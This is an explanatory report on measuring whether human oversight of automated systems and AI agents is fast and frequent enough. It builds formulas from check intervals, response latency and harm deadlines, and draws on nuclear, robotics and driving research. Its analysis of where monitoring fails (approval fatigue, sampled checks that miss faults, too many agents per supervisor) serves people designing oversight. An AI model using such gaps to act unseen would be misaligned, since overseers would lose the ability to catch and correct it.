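# Judging human oversight of automated systems by speed, unsupervised time and decisions per check

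## What is being rated, and why does time matter?

Human oversight of an automated system means that one or more people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person with every power the job requires can still fail by acting too late. For example, a supervisor on a factory floor may stand within reach of a robot arm's stop button. The button works, the supervisor knows what it does, and no manager would complain about a needless stop. If the arm suddenly swings towards a worker's hand, it will hit the hand before the supervisor can reach the button. But if the arm's motor slowly overheats, the supervisor has several minutes to press the button, which is enough time to prevent harm.

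The supervisor has the same authority in both cases but a different amount of time to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that too little time can make oversight ineffective. Someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough about the situation to act well. And if an override is available only for a split second, the person may have no real power to use it.

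A rating of oversight therefore has to cover the machine, the person and the setting together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) takes this view of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act over several steps towards a goal. Its unit of analysis includes the model, the software around it, the environment in which it acts and whoever delegates the work. The same model poses a small oversight problem when it edits a draft document and a much larger one when it is connected to a bank account. Anyone who sorts systems into oversight tiers, meaning classes that must meet the same oversight requirements, has to look at these connections as well as at the model.

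### Five quantities

An invented example helps define the quantities. A company runs software that pays its suppliers' invoices, and a clerk reviews the payments at eight, noon and four. At ten one morning, a corrupted supplier record causes the software to start sending money to the wrong account. At 10:06 the clerk receives an alert from the bank, stops the software and recalls the money.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
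|---|---|---|
| Decision tempo | The number of consequential decisions a system makes per unit of time | 40 payments an hour |
| Intervention latency | The time from the start of a fault until a human intervention takes effect, not counting any wait for the next scheduled check | 22 minutes: the stop and the recall take effect at 10:22 |
| Unsupervised duration | The time a system runs between one human check and the next | Four hours |
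| Decisions per check | The number of consequential decisions a system makes between two human checks | About 160 payments |
| Harm deadline | The time from the start of a fault until nobody can prevent or undo its harm | 30 minutes: after that the bank cannot recall the first wrong payment |

A check, or checkpoint, is a point at which a person reviews the system's work and can change or stop it. In the example, the alert brings the clerk in before the next checkpoint, with eight minutes to spare. Without the alert, the fault runs until noon. Those two hours do not count towards intervention latency because the review schedule causes them, not the clerk, who may work just as fast as before. The money is still lost, so a usable test has to combine the quantities.

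Decision tempo and decisions per check both depend on what counts as a consequential decision, but published figures often count something else, such as steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An agent that only reads files may take ten steps without making a consequential decision, while another may send a thousand emails in one step. Tempo is also hard to determine when several agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents that act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and notes that the activity compounds with the number of agents.

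Unsupervised duration is easy to confuse with the "time horizon" that researchers quote for AI models. As Zhu and Cai explain, a time horizon is how long people need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It measures task difficulty, not how long anyone can safely leave an agent alone.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms classify oversight by the person's position. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene while it runs. Research on automation also uses "out-of-the-loop" for a different problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes supervisors who still hold their post but have become passive and lose their grasp of the situation.

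Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in" the loop from one "on" the loop by their causal role. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no output without them. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default but they can redirect it. On an older scale of automation levels, Baum and Laux place the boundary between a computer that carries out its suggestion if the human approves and one that gives the human "a restricted time to veto" before acting.

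The label "human on the loop" does not specify how long the person has to intervene. It covers both a veto window of a day and one of half a second, though only the longer one allows time for thought. Requiring approval in advance gives the approver unlimited time only if the task can wait, and many tasks cannot. For software security work, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, people cannot approve each action, and the organisation must either automate the action without approval or not automate it at all. Even when each request can wait, hundreds of them can cause approval fatigue, in which reviewers scrutinise requests less as they pile up, and this can make approval meaningless. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight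 Work* that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

Which label applies also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for the driver to correct. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and has no real-time role in the braking. The same applies to work with AI agents. A developer who approves an agent's plan is in the loop for the plan. If the agent then takes fifty actions without a pause, the developer is at best on the loop for those, so "human in the loop" accurately describes only one of the fifty-one decisions.

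### Live oversight, later review and limits set in advance

Baum and Laux divide "on the loop" oversight into three modes according to when a person acts, and Faas and colleagues adopt these modes in their study of oversight work. In synchronous, or live, oversight, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, or later review, a person goes through logs or audits periodically, too late to change the decisions under review but in time to change future ones. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits before the system acts.

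Live oversight differs from later review in whether the overseer can still intervene, not in how much time has passed. Suppose the payment software held every payment until the clerk had gone through the day's batch. The clerk would check the software's choices hours after it made them but could still stop any of them, so Baum and Laux would class the arrangement as synchronous, with latency. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes the same distinction. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes real-time oversight as the window in which an operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. Holding payments widens that window by postponing the harm deadline, without requiring anyone to work faster.

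Faas and colleagues studied a case of later review. Over a three-month lecture period, eight tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used for their exercises. The tutors read anonymised conversation logs and had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer first wanted to establish how good the comments were, so he or she used them to update the assistant only once. Rating this arrangement by its weekly checks would therefore overrate it. The tutors also could not help a student who had already read a wrong answer. Faas and colleagues expect this kind of review to become more common because it scales better than live monitoring.

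Later review has one advantage over live oversight besides scale, because some faults are invisible in any single decision. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which overseers can assess only across many decisions, over days or weeks. They therefore divide oversight by task as well as by timing. Overseers correct single outputs in the real-time layer, look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system in the systemic layer, and enforce regulations and contracts in the compliance layer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) instead divides oversight into retrospective, real-time and continuous. It counts adjustable limits on automation among the real-time mechanisms, whereas Baum and Laux would treat them as anticipatory.

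Limits set in advance matter most when no human could react quickly enough. In Baum and Laux's car example, the driver cannot correct an emergency stop but may be able to adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand. A circuit breaker, which automatically pauses activity when a measured value crosses a limit, works on the same principle. So does a hard block, which the operator cannot override, unlike a soft warning. Baum and Laux think that setting limits in advance may still work for AI agents whose speed, opacity and scale make the other two modes unworkable.

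Mitchell and colleagues point out that because developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list every possible sequence of actions and every failure before deployment. They conclude that people must assess an agent's actions while it runs, even though agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. But some limits work without anyone predicting the particular fault. An overnight hold on all payments above a certain sum would catch a corrupted record, a fraud or a typing error, and give the clerk hours to find out which it was.

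### The four stages of an intervention

An intervention has four stages: noticing, understanding, deciding and taking effect. In the payment example, the clerk notices the bank's alert at 10:06. By 10:14 the clerk has compared the record with the invoice and understood that the record is corrupt and the supplier has not simply changed banks. At 10:17 the clerk decides to halt all payments, not just this supplier's. The software stops and the bank confirms the recall at 10:22.

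Nuclear safety analysts use a similar breakdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* is a method for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a given action. It divides what operators do into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination between teams. This coordination takes time whenever the person who notices a fault is not the person authorized to stop the machine.

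The NRC also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, operators miss a cue, misread the situation, choose badly or carry out the action wrongly. In the second, they do everything right but need more time than the plant allows. The method estimates a probability for each, using a comparison of the time available with the time required for the second and treating both times as uncertain. This distinction is useful outside nuclear plants too, because a remedy for one kind of failure can make the other more likely. For example, an operator who hurries to meet a deadline has less time to understand what is happening.

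Part of the delay is beyond the overseer's control. Overseers cannot notice a problem until there is some sign of it, and Gaube and colleagues list hidden, delayed and fragmented signals among the things that degrade monitoring. They add that the interval between a cue and the failure it precedes limits how timely any intervention can be. If the bank's alert had arrived at 10:25, the clerk would have had only five minutes to do sixteen minutes' work.

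An intervention also takes time to work after someone presses the stop button. A heavy robot arm takes time to come to rest, and payments may already be in the bank's queue. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against AI agents, and that consequential, irreversible actions may leave nothing to roll back. For such actions, the harm deadline passes when the agent acts, so only approval or a limit set in advance can help.

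### What "meaningful" oversight requires

Regulators and researchers often ask for oversight or control to be "meaningful". Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and that the term still has no generally accepted definition. They cite a version from Boardman and Butcher that refers to people's capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person has real influence over a decision before it is applied, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is little more than a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to step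 in and a way to change the result.

Information, authority, competence and time recur as requirements, though the wording varies. Sterz and colleagues, however, do not list time as a separate requirement. They say an effective overseer needs causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the role. They leave out competence because it works by making these conditions easier to meet, and they say time pressure undermines knowledge and, in extreme cases, power.

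That is probably the better explanation of why time matters, but a separate time condition is easier to check. It is hard to establish from outside whether a reviewer understood a case or felt free to object, whereas an organisation can time delays and count decisions in a log. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists "time for review" separately from explainability, expertise and authorisation, and one of its items is whether the organisation measures operators' average reaction time. But no item compares that reaction time with the time in which harm would occur, so an average of ten seconds could be excellent or useless.

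A person who intervenes only after a fault appears needs time to do so. Limits set in advance do not depend on this time, because the person does the thinking before the system runs. Time alone is never sufficient, however. A clerk with a whole afternoon for each payment will still approve a false invoice if the contract is in a file the clerk cannot open. People may also fail to use the time they have. Sterz and colleagues describe the overseer of a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

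## How can delay, unsupervised time and decision counts be combined into one test?

A combined test should measure what share of faults a person stops before the harm deadline, and how many decisions the system makes in the meantime. Suppose an online shop uses software to grant or refuse refunds. The software makes 12 decisions a minute, and a supervisor checks it every 30 minutes. Once a check begins, the supervisor needs 5 minutes to find a fault and stop the software. The payment provider holds each refund for 20 minutes, so the shop has 20 minutes from the start of a fault before the first wrong refund becomes final.

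The decision tempo r is 12 per minute and the unsupervised duration T is 30 minutes, so there are r × T = 360 decisions per check. The intervention latency L is 5 minutes and the harm deadline D is 20 minutes.

### How long a fault runs

The wait between the start of a fault and the next check ranges from almost zero to the full 30 minutes. If a fault is equally likely to start at any moment, the average wait is T/2. The fault therefore runs for T/2 + L on average, which is 20 minutes, and for T + L at worst, which is 35 minutes. At 12 decisions a minute, the software makes an average of 240 decisions during a fault and 420 at worst. The worst case exceeds the 360 decisions per check because the software keeps making decisions while the supervisor finds out what is wrong.

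The supervisor succeeds if the wait plus the latency is no longer than the deadline. The wait can therefore be at most D − L, or 15 minutes. Since waits are spread evenly between 0 and 30 minutes, half of all faults meet that condition. In general, the share of faults stopped in time is

(D − L) / T

with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any result above 1 counting as 1. In this example the average fault runs for exactly as long as the deadline allows. Anyone who compared only those two numbers would approve the arrangement, although it fails for every second fault.

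The formula does not include decision tempo. If the shop slows its software to 6 decisions a minute, the supervisor still stops half of faults in time, but only 120 decisions follow a fault on average. Tempo affects how much damage a late intervention allows. It affects the share of faults stopped in time only if it changes the deadline, for example when a fault becomes irreversible once the software has emptied an account.

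Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) bases an argument about weapons on the same quantity. Scharre calls it "damage potential", the damage a system could do after it fails and before a human operator can correct it. It depends on how long the correction takes and on the system's inherent hazard, which comes from its task and surroundings. For instance, a self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than among pedestrians.

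Scharre argues that the time to correction depends largely on the type of human control. An operator in the loop can halt a failing weapon before it does further damage. For an operator on the loop who watches continuously, T is close to zero, but communications and the need to understand the failure still cause delay. With the human out of the loop, the weapon could in the most extreme case keep engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre concludes that a weapon without a human in the loop carries a different degree of risk from an equivalent weapon with one, because each failure can last longer even if failures are no more frequent.

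### How often to check

To stop every fault in time, the interval between checks plus the latency (T + L) must be no greater than the deadline (D). With a latency of 5 minutes and a deadline of 20, the supervisor must check at least every 15 minutes. Halving the interval from 30 minutes to 15 raises the share of faults stopped in time from 50% to 100%, while cutting the latency from 5 minutes to 2 raises it only to 60%. If L alone is longer than D, no schedule of checks can stop faults in time, and the shop needs approval in advance or automatic limits.

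Engineers already apply this condition to automatic safety equipment, where a machine does the checking. They call the harm deadline the "process safety time". EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time between a failure in a process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. *The Importance of Time*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, quotes the matching rule from the safety standard IEC 61508. The interval between diagnostic tests (T) plus the time needed to reach a safe state (L) must be less than the process safety time (D).

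The deadline in such a rule needs a clear starting point. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), which reproduces an international standard for the process industry, gives the example of closing a valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. Engineers have to set the trigger far enough below the hazardous pressure to allow for response time and measurement accuracy. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing on automatic shutdown functions, counts process safety time from this trigger rather than the original fault, because it may be impossible to determine when the fault began. This choice matters a great deal for human oversight, because a deadline counted from the first alarm leaves out any time the fault ran before the alarm.

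Engineers also leave a margin. According to a common rule of thumb that Dearden discusses, the response time should be less than half the process safety time. If the shop applied this rule, T + L could be at most 10 minutes, so the supervisor would have to check every 5 minutes. Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary. Over ten years of service, it amounts to assuming that response time grows by about 7% a year, both for a valve in a dirty pipe and for an electrical switch that hardly ages. Dearden would instead estimate how slow the sensor, the control logic and the valve will each be at the end of their service life, and require that their total response time still fit within the process safety time.

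A supervisor's latency can vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose the refund supervisor needs 2 minutes for half of faults and 8 minutes for the other half. The average is still 5 minutes, but with a check every 15 minutes the supervisor now stops only 90% of faults in time. Some of the 8-minute interventions come too late, and the 2-minute ones don't offset this because a 5-minute response would also have been in time. Checking every 12 minutes would bring the share back to 100%. A test that uses average latency therefore needs a larger margin than one that uses the slowest plausible latency.

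### What a check costs and what it misses

Reading all 360 decisions at 10 seconds each takes 60 minutes. Since a new batch arrives every half hour, the shop needs two reviewers working without breaks. Checking more often does not reduce this work, because the smaller batches arrive more often. The number of reviewers depends only on tempo and reading time. At 12 decisions a minute and 10 seconds each, every minute the software runs creates two minutes of reading.

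*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the general constraint for institutions such as patent offices and courts. The number of items times the review time per item must not exceed the time the reviewers have. With one reviewer, the shop covers only half the load, so either 180 decisions in each batch go unread or each decision gets 5 seconds. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and a fixed reading time is a simplification, since reviewers' attention tends to fall as a batch gets longer. But the constraint is still a useful warning about growth, because Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

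Two reviewers would still finish too late. They would need 30 minutes to read a batch of 360 decisions, which is longer than the harm deadline. Reading time counts towards intervention latency, so reviewing every decision in batches is incompatible with a latency of 5 minutes. The reviewers would have to read decisions as the software makes them, or a supervisor would have to look at a sample.

If the supervisor reads only the 15 latest decisions, the reading takes two and a half minutes and leaves another two and a half to understand the fault and stop the software. If the fault makes one decision in ten wrong, the chance that at least one of the 15 is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. Even a supervisor who recognises every wrong decision will therefore miss about one fault in five at each check. At the original interval of 30 minutes, the share of faults stopped in time falls from 50% to 40%.

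A missed fault continues until a later check catches it. If each check misses a fault with probability m, the average run grows by T × m/(1 − m), which here is 7.5 minutes and 90 decisions. The run also no longer has a maximum length, because the supervisor can miss the fault any number of times.

| Interval between checks | Decisions per check | Decisions after a fault if no check misses it (average / worst) | Stopped in time if no check misses the fault | Stopped in time if each check misses one fault in five |
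|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 90 / 120 | 100% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 180 | 150 / 240 | 100% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 360 | 240 / 420 | 50% | 40% |
| 60 minutes | 720 | 420 / 780 | 25% | 20% |

Checking every 5 minutes gives the supervisor three chances to catch a fault before it is too late, so only one fault in 125 gets past all three if the checks are independent. But if the supervisor misses a fault because the log omits the customer's order number, the next two checks will miss it for the same reason. When every miss has a cause of this kind, the share of faults stopped in time stays at 80% even with a check every 5 minutes. Checking this often also takes half of the supervisor's working time, since each check requires two and a half minutes of reading.

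### Several agents for one supervisor

One way to fill the other half is to give the supervisor more software to watch. Suppose the shop runs several copies of its refund agent, and the supervisor checks each in turn for two and a half minutes. The interval between checks of any one agent is two and a half minutes times the number of agents, so adding agents weakens the oversight of each one even though each works exactly as before. If the sample never misses a fault, a supervisor with six agents checks each every 15 minutes and stops every fault in time. With 12 agents the supervisor stops half the faults in time, and with 24 a quarter.

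In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich give a similar calculation for how many robots one person can operate. "Neglect time" (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable level, and "interaction effort" (IE) is roughly the time a person needs to deal with the robot. The robot's demand on attention is IE/(IE + NT), and the number of robots a person can handle, called "fan-out", is the inverse, (IE + NT)/IE. If each refund agent can go without attention for 12.5 minutes and then needs 2.5 minutes, it takes up a sixth of the supervisor's time, and the fan-out is six.

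Neglect time may be longer than the time a robot can safely go unsupervised, because it ends only when the robot stops being effective, and a robot may appear effective until the moment it causes harm. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that closes rapidly on its target while heading into a dead end. They also note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, which is a poor solution if the aim is to arrive quickly but may be a good one if the robot's job is to examine rocks and trees along the way.

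Experience with fan-out suggests that the formula is too generous. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, first measured neglect time in advance by giving simulated robots random goals and timing them until they reached the goal or got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use, because people redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead and set short goals when they did not trust the robots with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with "activity time", the time a robot actually keeps making progress between instructions, and divided that by interaction time.

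They also argue that interaction time should grow with the number of robots, since the operator has to choose which robot to attend to and recall what it was doing. If each agent in the round adds six seconds to every check the refund supervisor makes, checking six agents takes 18.6 minutes instead of 15, and the supervisor can safely handle only five. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) adds that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator regains awareness of its state, so the operator must return before the neglect time is over. In the refund example, the time spent regaining awareness is part of the latency.

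Not all agents need equally frequent checks. Senders's work on instrument panels offers a way to add up unequal demands. In research for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, treated a person at a panel as a single channel that can attend to one dial at a time. To reconstruct a moving signal from separate looks, an ideal observer has to look at least twice in each cycle of its fastest movement. If W is the signal's highest frequency, that makes 2W looks per second. A look takes longer when the observer has to read the dial more precisely, so the workload of one instrument is

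2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

where A is the size of the signal's swings, E the error the observer can accept, K the time needed to take in one bit of information, and C a fixed time for moving and settling the eyes. The workload of the panel is the sum over all its instruments. For example, a gauge whose fastest swing takes a minute needs a look every 30 seconds. At 2 seconds a look, it occupies a fifteenth of the observer's time, and 15 such gauges occupy all of it.

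Senders and colleagues report good agreement between their theory's predictions and an earlier experiment on four signals, even though the people in it watched only for large deviations, as most real operators do, and did not have to reconstruct the signals. They attribute this to all four signals having the same power and the deviations that counted being the same size. The theory describes operators near their limit. Senders and colleagues found underloaded operators harder to analyse, which is a serious gap for overseers who wait hours for something to happen.

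The same addition works for a mixed group of agents. Suppose three refund agents each need a check every 15 minutes, and 12 agents that only draft replies to customers each need one every hour. If each check takes two and a half minutes, the refund agents take half the supervisor's time and the drafting agents take the other half. One supervisor can do all the checks, but only on a strict timetable of three refund checks and three drafting checks every 15 minutes.

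Crandall and colleagues use a stricter test for mixed teams, in which each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to deal with the whole team. The supervisor has far too many agents to pass this test, because a round of all 15 takes more than half an hour. The stricter test is the better guide unless somebody enforces the timetable, because a supervisor with no spare minutes cannot catch up after even one fault. When two agents need attention at once, one has to wait, and Senders and colleagues propose using the mathematics of queues to estimate how often people miss something as a result.

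### Where the model breaks down

The formulas count every decision equally, but some decisions can matter far more than others. Suppose 350 of the 360 refunds in a batch are for €100 and ten are for €10,000. The ten large refunds make up 74% of the money. A supervisor could approve those ten in advance with less than two minutes of reading per half hour, which would protect more money than halving the interval for all 360. The shop could count euros at risk per check instead of decisions, which is close to what Scharre means by inherent hazard. For many systems, though, there is no agreed unit for comparing different decisions, such as wrongly refusing a refund and leaking an address.

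Also, many faults start after a software update or a change in the data rather than at random moments. If the shop installs updates straight after each check, the faults they cause go unchecked for the full 30 minutes and the supervisor stops none of them in time. If it installs updates 5 minutes before a check, the supervisor stops these faults within 10 minutes. The average interval is the same in both cases, so a rating based on T alone would also be the same.

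Several agents can fail together from the same cause. Scharre warns that one flaw could make large numbers of weapons of the same type fail simultaneously. If all six refund agents fail at once and the supervisor immediately starts stopping them one by one, at 5 minutes each, the fourth stops just at the deadline and the last two stop too late. A single control that stops all six would solve that problem, but the fan-out formula does not account for such a control.

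The harm deadline sorts faults into those stopped in time and those stopped too late, which is too simple because a late stop can still prevent some of the harm. A supervisor who stops the refund software after 25 minutes loses the refunds from the first 5 minutes but can still cancel the rest. Across all faults, an average of 45 decisions can no longer be reversed, rather than 240. Other harms accelerate as a fault continues. If the damage doubles every 5 minutes, a fault of average length multiplies the starting damage by 16, but the average multiple across all faults is about 30 because the longest faults contribute so much. For harm of this kind, the worst-case time T + L is a better basis for a rating than the average.

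The deadline, D, is often the least certain number. The shop knows the deadline set by the payment provider's 20-minute hold, but nobody can look up how long a false statement to a customer takes to do irreversible harm. If D is somewhere between 10 and 40 minutes, the share of faults stopped in time could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. An estimate can also go out of date when developers connect the software to new tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a "control lag" in which consequential changes to a system arrive faster than people can assess them and adapt the safeguards.

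A cautious assessor would use the shortest plausible deadline. A regulator who made T + L ≤ D the condition for an oversight tier would have to say who estimates D. The organisation running the system can sometimes set the deadline instead of estimating it. If the payment provider agreed to hold refunds for 35 minutes instead of 20, the shop could keep its half-hourly checks, and a supervisor who missed nothing would stop every fault in time.

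## How quickly and reliably can a person step in?

Britain's nuclear regulator expects a plant to get through roughly the first half hour of a fault without help from its operators. The driver of a self-driving car may have ten seconds to take over. Much of the difference comes from how much the person has to understand before acting.

### The half-hour rule in nuclear plants

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, automatic systems should provide it. A plant's safety analysis can normally count operators as a safeguard only after that time.

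The 30 minutes start when the instruments show the operators that the plant needs protection. In that time, they detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. If they would need longer, the analysis has to use the longer time. They must then finish the action before the last moment when starting the safety system would still make the plant safe.

For example, suppose a crew would be ready to act 12 minutes after the alarm, and the action takes 5 minutes. The analysis assumes the crew can't start until minute 30, so the action ends at minute 35. The plan passes if the safety system has to be running by minute 50, but fails if the deadline is minute 25, even though the crew would probably finish at minute 17.

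The association of Western European nuclear regulators counts its 30 minutes from the event that causes the fault, whereas the British rule counts from the alarm. If the alarm sounds ten minutes after the event, the crew has 20 minutes to think under the association's rule and 30 under the British one. Actions outside the control room take longer. For these, ONR wants at least 30 minutes for diagnosis in the control room, plus time to pass on the instruction, walk to the equipment and operate it. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum, but ONR warns that even this may not be enough.

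The half hour is a design principle, meant to make engineers build automatic systems that can cope alone for long enough. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that operators are most likely to make errors just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they do not yet understand. For the same reason, operators may start a safety system early but should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

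In an early US study, NRC researchers recorded 24 groups of operators from three utilities in ten simulator exercises. The operators' response times generally fell within the intervals allowed by a draft standard. This suggests the draft was realistic for those events, but an operator can respond in time and still do the wrong thing.

The British rule also has exceptions. A crane driver may get credit for reacting in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. Before crediting a fast response to an alarm at an existing plant, ONR looks for similar conditions. The alarm has to be unambiguous and prominent enough for operators to notice it in time. The action has to be simple and set out in written instructions, operators have to practise it regularly, and the equipment has to confirm that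 it worked. The analysis must also account for operators' other tasks at the time and leave a margin for a slower response than expected.

American standards have used time in a similar way. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set the times a design had to meet before its safety analysis could count on operators to act. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition gave simple timing requirements for early design work, when engineers decide whether a person or an automatic system should start a safety function. The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which covers how plants calculate, validate and track these times.

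The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered imposing its own time criterion. *Item B-17* records a 1982 assessment in which NRC staff assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 actions in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. The staff thought a more rigorous analysis might raise or lower the proposal's cost-benefit score by a factor of 10 to 100. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without new requirements, judging that better training, simulators modelled on each plant, new emergency procedures and plant-by-plant safety reviews had dealt with the concern.

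### How failure falls as time grows

The IDHEAS-ECA method for estimating operator failures belongs to the field of human reliability analysis. The field's best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, set out in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP includes a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that operators fail to diagnose a fault within a given number of minutes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *An algorithm for evaluating time-related human reliability* that analysts start with the deadline and subtract the time needed to notice the cue and carry out the action. The remaining time is available for diagnosis, and analysts use the curve to convert it into a probability of failure.

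Analysts still widely use the THERP curve, although it rests on expert judgment more than four decades old, as Jung, Kim and Park (2024) point out in *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability*.

A different kind of curve uses the ratio between the time available and the time required. Kim and colleagues apply it to a crew that has to start a backup pump when the other feedwater pumps fail. The crew needs 14.2 minutes and has 45. The probability that it finishes too late is

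1 − Φ( ln(time available / time required) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ describes how much response times vary. Kim and colleagues set σ at 0.34, which means that about one response in twenty takes at least 75% longer than the typical one. Putting other deadlines into the same formula gives the following results.

| Time available | Probability of finishing too late |
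|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 85% |
| 14.2 minutes | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 16% |
| 30 minutes | 1.4% |
| 45 minutes | 0.035% |

A crew whose typical response time equals the deadline is late half the time. In the table, extending the deadline from 20 minutes to 30 cuts the risk by a factor of 11, but ten more minutes would make almost no difference to a crew that already had two hours.

The formula covers lateness but not mistakes. Another method, SPAR-H, adjusts the probability of a wrong diagnosis according to the time available. It normally puts this probability at 1 in 100. The probability rises to 1 in 10 if the person has only just enough time, and SPAR-H treats failure as certain if they have too little. It falls to 1 in 1,000 if they have considerable time to spare, and to 1 in 10,000 if they have more than twice the time required.

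All these methods need someone to decide when the clock starts, and Kim and colleagues show how much that choice can matter. In a hypothetical accident, the crew has to begin an emergency method of cooling the reactor no later than 1,872 minutes after shutdown. A water tank runs low at minute 1,380, and a valve that the crew has to check opens at minute 1,782. The crew has 31 hours if the analyst counts from shutdown, 8 hours if they count from the tank running low, and 90 minutes if they count from the valve opening. The crew also reaches the instruction about the tank at minute 24, almost a day before it applies, and will have to find its place again when the alarm sounds. Kim and colleagues allow five minutes for finding it.

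### Predictions compared with real crews

Two large studies have compared such predictions with what crews did in simulators. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012) review the results for ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*. In the larger study, 14 European crews dealt with simulated accidents, including a ruptured tube in a steam generator. Two teams of analysts used ASEP to predict how often crews would fail at each task, and independent assessors compared the predictions with how the crews performed.

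For the hardest task in the ruptured-tube accidents, one team of analysts predicted a failure probability of 2.5%. All seven crews that faced it failed. The analysts had assumed that crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they were following the emergency procedures, but the crews had to keep reassessing the situation and making new plans. Seven other crews faced a related task under different conditions and all succeeded, but the analysts had barely distinguished between the two tasks.

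The same team did include diagnosis when it analysed accidents in which the plant lost its feedwater. This time its prediction for one task was too cautious, with a failure probability of 31% when none of seven crews failed. Liao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a pessimistic assumption about the time crews had for diagnosis.

The overoptimistic prediction is the more serious error, and the evidence that it was wrong is much stronger. Seven crews in a row would still succeed about 7% of the time if the true failure rate were 31%, but seven failures in a row would be practically impossible if the rate were 2.5%. A timing estimate can therefore be badly wrong if it omits a stage of the intervention, even when its figures for the other stages are accurate.

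### Taking back the wheel

Research on automated driving separates two of these stages more clearly than most, because drivers can put their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. On average, drivers took just under three seconds to respond when they had to take over. They were slower if they were holding a phone or another device, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

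Average response time is hard to use as a standard because it depends on urgency. Drivers who have plenty of time often use it, so the slower responses in an experiment with a generous deadline don't show that drivers need that long. Practice also makes the results better than they would be on a real road, where a driver may not have had to take over for months.

A driver can respond quickly but take much longer to regain full control. In a simulator experiment described in *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably after the automation switched off, so timing only their first touch of the wheel would have missed most of the recovery.

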